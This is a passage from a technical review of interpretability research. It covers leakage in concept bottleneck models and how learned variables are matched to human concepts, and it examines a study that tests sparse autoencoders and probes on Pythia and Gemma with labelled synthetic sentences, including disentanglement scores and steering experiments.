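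Leakage is zero if the named variables contain no information about the excluded factors. Alignment ensures this, because each named variable then depends only on one named concept and noise. The guarantee covers only inputs for which alignment holds, and a network trained on centred shapes may lose alignment when the shapes move. Zero leakage does not ensure alignment. For example, if position is the excluded factor, two variables that each blend shape with size have zero leakage because they contain no information about position, but they are not aligned.

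Marconato and colleagues also claim that zero leakage proves a variable carries no information about the excluded factors, but they apply a standard inequality from information theory in the wrong direction. For example, a variable for shape that also encodes the shape's vertical position leaks nothing about a label that depends only on horizontal position. A leakage score of zero therefore shows only that the variable carries no information about the label being tested.

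Parisini and colleagues measure leakage as how much more information a learned concept gives about the label than the concept's true value does, divided by the label's entropy. If the label is the toy's size and colour is independent of size, m has the maximum score of 1, because m determines size and true colour gives no information about it. They also replaced all the learned concept values in trained models with the true ones. The last column of the table shows how much lower label accuracy then was than with a final layer trained on true concepts.

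| Synthetic dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Concepts as probabilities | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | Concepts as unbounded scores | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | More weight on concept labels | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Less weight on concept labels | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | More weight on concept labels | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
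| 3dshapes | Less weight on concept labels | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

On 3dshapes, both models predicted every concept and label correctly, but one of them failed on most pictures when given the true concept values. Parisini and colleagues selected these pairs for their similar accuracy, so the table shows that models with similar accuracy can differ in this way, but not how often they do. In a broader set of models on eight datasets or versions of datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and the shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

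Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, found leakage with a different score, also on a scale from 0 to 1. They predicted the label from the concepts least related to it, first using the learned values and then the true ones. The score is the average advantage of the learned values as they added more concepts. A standard concept bottleneck model trained on human labels scored 0.18 on Shapes3d, although its concept predictions were almost perfect, and 0.41 on photographs of celebrities, where they were less accurate.

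A low score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the score of Parisini and colleagues to four architectures, with one training run each. The standard bottleneck scored 0.05, the worst architecture 0.11 and the best 0.002, but the best scored so low only because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts any such bypass of the concepts as a possible channel for leakage.

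One remedy is to train the concept extractor separately and round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the final layer. Rounding turns m back into colour, and Parisini and colleagues measured almost no leakage in models of this type. Rounding would not fix a "red" variable that equals 1 for some blue objects, because those values would stay at 1.

### Attaching five names

Suppose a method has recovered five variables up to order and sign. The variables have 5! = 120 possible orders and 2⁵ = 32 possible choices of sign, so five concepts can be matched to them in 3,840 ways. Identifying the correct match requires labelled examples.

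If recovery is exact and the labels are precise numbers, one labelled picture is usually enough to identify the concept's variable. When the label for colour is 1.4 and exactly one learned variable equals 1.4 or −1.4, that variable is colour, and the comparison also gives its sign. If the scale is also unknown, identification takes two pictures, because any single value can be rescaled to match any label, but rescaling doesn't change the ratio between two values.

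Yes-or-no labels carry less information. With three pictures, each concept has a pattern of three answers. A pattern and its opposite count as the same while the sign is unknown, so there are only four distinguishable patterns, too few for five concepts. Four pictures give eight patterns, which is enough if the pictures are chosen well. With ten random pictures, if the five concepts are independent and each is present half the time, the chance that at least two of them remain indistinguishable is below 2%.

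Marconato and colleagues estimate that the number of examples needed to name ℓ yes-or-no concepts grows in proportion to ℓ if the representation is aligned, because changing each concept once reveals its variable. Without alignment, it may take up to 2^ℓ examples, or 32 for five concepts, because every combination of concepts may have its own unrelated code. The pattern argument suggests that the number for an aligned representation grows more slowly than ℓ when each example is labeled for all the concepts.

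Because labels contain errors and recovery is imperfect, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane fit each concept's labels with a regression on all the learned variables in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*. A penalty pushes the coefficients of irrelevant variables to zero. The method then chooses the one-to-one matching between concepts and variables with the largest total coefficients, which an algorithm can find without trying every possible matching. The signs of the coefficients give the signs of the concepts.

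For d variables, their theorem guarantees a correct matching, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of labelled examples n satisfies

n ≥ 64c²σ²(p + √(8p log(d/δ)) + 8 log(d/δ)) / E²

Here σ is the size of the noise in the labels, and p is the number of coefficients for each variable, which is 1 for a straight-line relation. E is half the strength of the weakest relation between a concept and its variable. The constant c is close to 1 when the learned variables are almost uncorrelated and grows as more correlation is allowed. Since d appears only inside a logarithm, when δ is 0.05, going from five variables to 1,000 roughly doubles the number of examples needed. With c close to 1 and noise a tenth as strong as the relation, five concepts need about 110 examples.

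The theorem also requires correlations between learned variables to stay below 1/14, or about 0.07, and correlations between real concepts will often be higher. In simulations, the method still made few errors with much higher correlations. The next table shows the share of variables that the linear version matched wrongly on two benchmarks, after different methods had recovered the variables. R² measures how well the matched variable predicts its concept.

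| Benchmark and recovery method | 10 examples | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | R² with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action sparsity, DMS-VAE | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Action sparsity, iVAE | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Causal3DIdent images, CITRIS-VAE | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Causal3DIdent images, iVAE | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 |

The first two rows use the same ten true variables, but the first needs about 20 labelled examples and the second more than 1,000, because the variables in the second were recovered less well. With 10,000 examples, all the names in the second row are correct, yet the variables still predict their concepts poorly, and replacing the linear fit with a neural network raises R² only to 0.31. Using labels to name a variable does not remove anything that recovery left mixed into it. Each example needs a label for every concept,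 so 100 examples with ten concepts require 1,000 judgements.

All of this assumes that the person's concepts are the recovered variables, possibly in a different order and each transformed by its own function. An extended version allows each concept to be a function of a known group of variables. Fokkema and colleagues show how to find the variable for colour if there is one, but they do not establish whether a given person's idea of colour is among the variables.

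### Whose concepts?

Marconato and colleagues object to earlier work on the grounds that people differ in their concepts. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" to understand a diagnosis, while the word means nothing to the patient. Two people may also use the same word for different properties. Labels from a public dataset or from crowd workers can mix several meanings, and a model that fits them may match nobody's concept exactly.

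A shared name does not guarantee shared labels. Debole and colleagues gave three vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, the names of concepts that people had already labelled in three datasets. For birds, the best model had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. For celebrity faces, the best model reached 0.69 and 0.67. For Shapes3d, the model they rate best reached only about 0.3 on both measures, probably more because the synthetic pictures were unfamiliar than because the model had a different idea of colour or shape. The study compared models with people, so it doesn't measure how much people disagree with one another.

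Marconato and colleagues reply by defining alignment relative to a stated vocabulary. Suppose one person sorts toys by redness r and brightness b, and another sorts them by brightness and vividness, defined as r + b. Learned variables for r and b are aligned with the first person's concepts but not the second's, because r equals vividness minus brightness and changes whenever brightness changes at a fixed vividness. A representation with a third variable for r + b can serve both people, each using a different pair.

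This answers the objection as far as the definition goes, but it narrows every claim of alignment. A variable matches the concept of redness only for one person, or for a group that uses the word the same way, and someone has to collect labels from them. Marconato and colleagues suggest training the model on general labels and then adjusting it with a few personal ones, or asking the person only about the concepts that match worst. Finding those concepts without a full set of labels is an open problem. The match doesn't have to be perfect, since people communicate well enough without fully agreeing on what words mean, and it only has to cover the concepts that the explanations mention. For example, if a model explains its judgments of whether apples are ripe in terms of red but not blue, only its variable for red has to match the person's concept.

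The definition lets a representation keep unnamed variables alongside the named ones, but a designer must still decide whether the model may use them. The biopsy model makes worse recommendations if it ignores the spread of the cancer, but if it uses that information through an unnamed variable, an explanation in terms of the named concepts omits part of the reason for its recommendation. Parisini and colleagues found that concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number, owe most of their accuracy to information beyond the concepts. Debole and colleagues add that it is unclear whether designers should always avoid such leakage, because in some settings it makes models more robust when people correct the models' concepts.

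People can also add new concepts to their vocabulary. Biologists had to develop a science to identify and describe the processes that ripen an apple, and a representation that separates those processes could be aligned with a biologist's concepts even if a shopper couldn't understand it. If a recovered variable has no name yet, people can at least study it separately, whereas a leaky variable mixes it into something that already has a different name.

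## A test of recovery on language models with known concepts

Nobody knows the true concept vectors of a language model, so most of the evidence on sparse autoencoders concerns agreement between runs. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, instead choose the concepts in advance and define each one as a label on a sentence. They generate sentences from a grammar that labels each one for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and pass the sentences through a language model. They then test whether common methods find these four properties in the model's representations, and whether steering with what the methods found changes one property at a time.

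### Sentences with four labels

The grammar is a set of templates with phrases to fill them. A negative fantasy sentence might have "the evil sorcerer" as its subject, and a neutral sentence might have "announces" as its verb. The sentences vary in voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). Mueller and colleagues treat each of these 11 values as a separate yes-or-no concept when they measure correlations. They generated more than 382,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences.

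They can also make two values occur together in the training sentences. The main experiments link the science domain with positive sentiment, and a repeat links the past tense with the passive voice. If half the sentences are in the past tense and half are passive, a correlation of 0.5 means that 25% of the sentences have one without the other. At 0.9 only 5% do, and at 1.0 none do. The test sentences don't have these correlations, so a method that has learned a blend of the two concepts scores lower.

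The language models are Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, with about 70 million and 2 billion parameters. They stay fixed, and only the methods that search their representations are trained on the sentences. Linear probes use the labels, while four kinds of autoencoder train without them: the standard version with an L1 penalty; TopK; the sparse shift autoencoder, which trains on differences between sentences; and SpADE, which activates a feature according to the distance between the representation and a learned point. Mueller and colleagues also tested published autoencoders that other researchers had trained on large collections of natural text.

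The models' activations contain information about the concepts. Linear probes on the middle layer of each model detected their own concepts almost perfectly and performed at chance on the others.

### Probes against single features

For each concept, Mueller and colleagues pick the feature whose activation correlates most strongly with the label on the training sentences. They then measure that correlation on the test sentences and average it over concepts to get the MCC. Because they score the feature on separate, uncorrelated sentences, the MCC largely avoids the inflation that Joshi and colleagues describe in *Who Guards the Guardians?*.

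The probes scored well above every autoencoder. The sparse shift autoencoder did best among the methods without labels, and TopK also did well, though it was weaker on positive sentiment. The published autoencoders roughly matched the ones trained on the artificial sentences, but were much better at finding the past tense. Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods to anyone who knows in advance which concepts they want.

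The comparison gives the probes an advantage, because a probe combines every entry of the representation while the autoencoder has to represent the concept with a single feature. To measure the effect, Mueller and colleagues trained probes that could use at most k of an autoencoder's features. For most autoencoders, the scores began to level off at about ten features, and with TopK and the sparse shift autoencoder they came close to the score of a probe on the full representation. Much of the gap therefore comes from requiring one feature per concept.

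The standard autoencoder was an exception, as its results did not level off even between 10 and 50 features. Its codes were hardly sparse, with over 40% of entries non-zero, compared with about 2% for TopK on Pythia and under 1% for TopK on Gemma.

The probes and SpADE kept roughly the same scores up to a correlation of 0.5 in the training data, then declined. In the repeat with tense and voice, the probes remained far ahead, but their scores dropped sharply from a correlation of 0.9. The sparse shift autoencoder's score held steady until the correlation reached 1.0. Its theorem predicts this, because only a perfect correlation removes every pair of sentences in which one concept changes without the other. However, this autoencoder was trained on the last layer of each model and the other methods on the middle layer, so the layer may explain part of its advantage.

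Mueller and colleagues argue that, in theory, a couple of sentences that break the pairing are enough to separate two concepts. But most methods got worse once the correlation exceeded 0.5, even though many sentences still broke the pairing.

### Four scores and what they diagnose

A low MCC could mean that each feature blends several concepts or that several features share one concept. To tell these apart, Mueller and colleagues use four scores from *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022): disentanglement (D), completeness (C), informativeness (I) and explicitness (E).

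The first two come from an importance matrix, which records how much each feature contributes when a probe trained on the features predicts each concept. Each column is rescaled to add up to 1. Here is an example with two concepts and three features.

| Feature | Past tense | Positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

Disentanglement (D), the score that Leemann and colleagues used for their image encoders, measures whether each feature corresponds to only one concept. We rescale each feature's row to sum to 1, and the feature's score is 1 minus the row's entropy, with the number of concepts as the base of the logarithm. Each row in the table has only one non-zero entry, so every entropy is 0 and D = 1.

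Completeness does the same for columns, with the number of features as the base of the logarithm. The column for past tense is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and its entropy is log₃ 2, or 0.63, so its score is 0.37. Positive sentiment depends on a single feature and scores 1. Averaging the two scores gives C = 0.68. Splitting past tense over two features lowered completeness but did not affect disentanglement.

If sentiment depended equally on features 2 and 3, feature 2 would be equally important to both concepts and score 0. The overall D weights each feature by its share of the total importance, which is one half for feature 2, so D would fall to 0.5.

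Informativeness measures how well a sufficiently powerful probe can predict the concepts from all the features together. Mueller and colleagues use the probe's accuracy. Explicitness measures how simple a probe can be and still do well. One trains probes of increasing capacity, such as decision trees of increasing depth, and plots the error of each. The area between this curve and the lowest error reached is then compared with the area for a standard case in which the error falls in a straight line from a baseline to the best possible value:

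E = 1 − (area above the lowest error) / (area in the straight-line case)

Suppose probes of capacity 1, 2 and 3 have errors of 0.4, 0.1 and 0, with a baseline of 1. The area under the curve is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.3, and the straight-line area is 1, so E = 0.7. If the simplest probe is already the best, E = 1. E is also 1 when the features contain no information and no probe can do better than the simplest one, so a high E is informative only if I is also high.

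Eastwood and colleagues link combinations of perfect scores to the kinds of recovery from the first section.

| Scores equal to 1 | Recovery up to |
|---|---|
| I and E | An invertible linear map |
| D, C and I | Order and a separate invertible function for each concept |
| D, C, I and E | Order and sign |

The last row includes sign but not scale because all variables are first standardised to variance 1. The links require the simplest probe to be linear. Those involving D and C also require that a feature's importance be zero only if the probe ignores it. The proofs also assume exactly as many features as concepts. For the rotated colour and size from the first section, I and E are 1, while D and C are 0.

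### High disentanglement, low completeness

All the autoencoders had high disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but relatively low completeness. Mueller and colleagues conclude that most features respond to only one of the concepts, while each concept is spread over many features. They interpret this as recovery up to an invertible linear map.

Because there are thousands of features and only four concepts, no such map can be strictly invertible. The high I and E mean that a simple probe can read the concepts from the features, but a linear probe could already read them from the original representation. These scores therefore show that the autoencoder kept the information, but give no evidence that it separated the concepts.

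That evidence has to come from D, which can be misleadingly high when there are many features. Joshi and colleagues constructed representations in which every feature was a linear blend of the true variables. D was about 0.42 with 1.5 features per variable and rose to about 0.80 with ten, even though every feature was still a blend. The autoencoders here have hundreds of features for every labelled value. D also measures only the labelled concepts, so a feature that responds to both tense and sentence length can still get a perfect score.

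A concept can have low completeness even when ten features are nearly enough to read it, because a probe may spread its weights over many features that carry much the same information. Judging by the share of active entries, the TopK dictionary for Pythia has about 5,000 features. A concept split evenly over ten of them would have a completeness of 1 − log 10 / log 5,000, or 0.73. A score of 0.5 would correspond to an even split over about 70.

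### Steering one feature at a time

If each feature responds to one concept, we might expect changing a feature to change only that concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues choose one feature for each concept value and set it to five times its highest activation on the training sentences. They decode the altered code back into a representation and add back the autoencoder's reconstruction error, so that the representation changes only because of the altered feature. They then use probes on the model's last layer to measure the effect on every concept.

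They summarise the effects with two ratios. Selectivity divides a feature's effect on its own concept by the sum of its effects on all the others. Independence divides the same effect by the sum of the effects of other concepts' features on that concept. Both sums exclude other values of the same concept, because making a sentence more positive should also make it less negative.

Neither ratio has an upper limit, and a value of 1 is not a perfect score. For positive sentiment, a selectivity of 0.30 means that the side effects on the eight values of other concepts add up to 3.3 times the intended effect, so they average about 40% of it.

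The table gives the average ratios for features chosen by their estimated effect on the last-layer probes.

| Autoencoder | Training correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Standard | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
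| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Steering usually increased the intended concept, but it also changed many others. This happened even when the concepts were almost uncorrelated in the training sentences, so correlated training data cannot be the main cause. A few features were much more selective than average. The best, from the sparse shift autoencoder on Pythia at a correlation of 0.9, had a selectivity of 2.74 and probably accounts for a good part of the unusually high average of 0.62.

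In one example, Gemma originally continued "Once upon a time" by writing about buying pencils. With a science feature from an autoencoder trained on sentences where science and positive sentiment were uncorrelated, it wrote about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. With a feature from an autoencoder trained on sentences where the two always occurred together, it wrote about a girl who had a heart condition and was also brave.

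### Effects that add up

Mueller and colleagues also steered with two features at once. They call the features disjoint if their combined effect on a concept equals the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a tense feature raises the score for positive sentiment by 2, and a science feature raises it by 1. If steering with both raises it by 3, the features are disjoint, although neither is selective.

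The sums predicted the combined effects almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 or higher in all but two of the reported cases. Those two, both for the standard autoencoder on Gemma, had values of 0.93 and 0.94. Training correlations of 0.9 made no difference. Someone who has measured the side effects of each feature can therefore predict those of a combination.

Mueller and colleagues originally took the result to mean that the features act on separate subspaces of the representation. This seems too strong, because if the later layers respond roughly linearly to the vectors that steering adds, the effects of any two vectors will add up, even if they point in nearly the same direction. The result may hold automatically for the sparse shift autoencoder, whose R² was 1.00 in every case. It was trained on the last layer, and if steering took place there too, a linear probe on that layer would make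 the effects add up exactly. The paper's 2026 revision describes disjointness more cautiously as the absence of interaction between features.

### How a perfect reading can steer badly

The correlational scores depend on when a feature is active, whereas steering depends on the vector that the decoder adds. The importance matrix above can show how these come apart. Let the representation have two entries, one for tense and one for sentiment, and give the three features these decoder vectors:

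- Feature 1: (1, 0.5)
- Feature 2: (1, −0.5)
- Feature 3: (0, 1)

Suppose features 1 and 2 always have the same activation, which depends only on tense. Their vectors add to (2, 0), so the sentiment parts cancel and the reconstruction is exact. Both features track tense perfectly, and a linear probe can read both concepts. D, I and E are therefore all 1, and C is 0.68 if the probe gives the two features equal weight. But if we raise feature 1 alone, sentiment moves half as far as tense. This effect never shows up in ordinary sentences, because feature 2 always cancels it.

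In this example, steering with both features would change only tense. Something similar could be true in the experiment, where the low completeness means that a single feature is only part of what represents the concept. But the experiment did not test steering with groups of features.

Arad and colleagues had found that the features that detect a concept in the input differ from those that control it in the output. This difference could also explain some of the side effects, but not all of them. The overall pattern was the same when Mueller and colleagues chose features by their correlation with the labels instead of their estimated effect on the output. Choosing by estimated effect changed the probes' scores more, but gave slightly lower selectivity and independence.

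The language model itself may also link the concepts. If scientific writing in its training data is usually neutral in tone, making a text more scientific might make a neutral continuation more likely, even if the steering vector is perfectly accurate. Mueller and colleagues attribute the side effects mainly to the autoencoders, because the last-layer probes perform at chance on each other's concepts. But that result shows only that the probes separate the concepts on ordinary sentences. The reported selectivity scores cover only autoencoders, so we don't know whether a steering vector made from labels would have fewer side effects.

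### Larger models and natural text

Both models are small by current standards, and the experiment covers only four concepts, each with a few discrete values. The sentences are also much more uniform than natural text. Some of the grammar's phrases carry two labels, such as "the evil sorcerer", which is both fantasy and negative. Steering a feature for this phrase should change both concepts, which the selectivity score would count as a failure. The main steering results also come from probes on the last layer, not from the text the model writes.

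Evidence from larger tests is mixed. According to Mueller and colleagues, on benchmarks with more concepts, such as AxBench, autoencoders also generally do worse than simple methods like probes and differences between average representations. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes this for steering, arguing that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. AxBench evaluates one concept at a time, so a high score would not show that the other concepts stay fixed.

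*RAVEL*, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether methods can separate different attributes in a larger model, Llama2-7B. The best method on the benchmark looks for representations spread over many activations and requires them to satisfy several causal criteria at once. This result fits the finding that one feature is rarely enough, and suggests that a method may separate concepts better if its training objective includes the effects of changing them.
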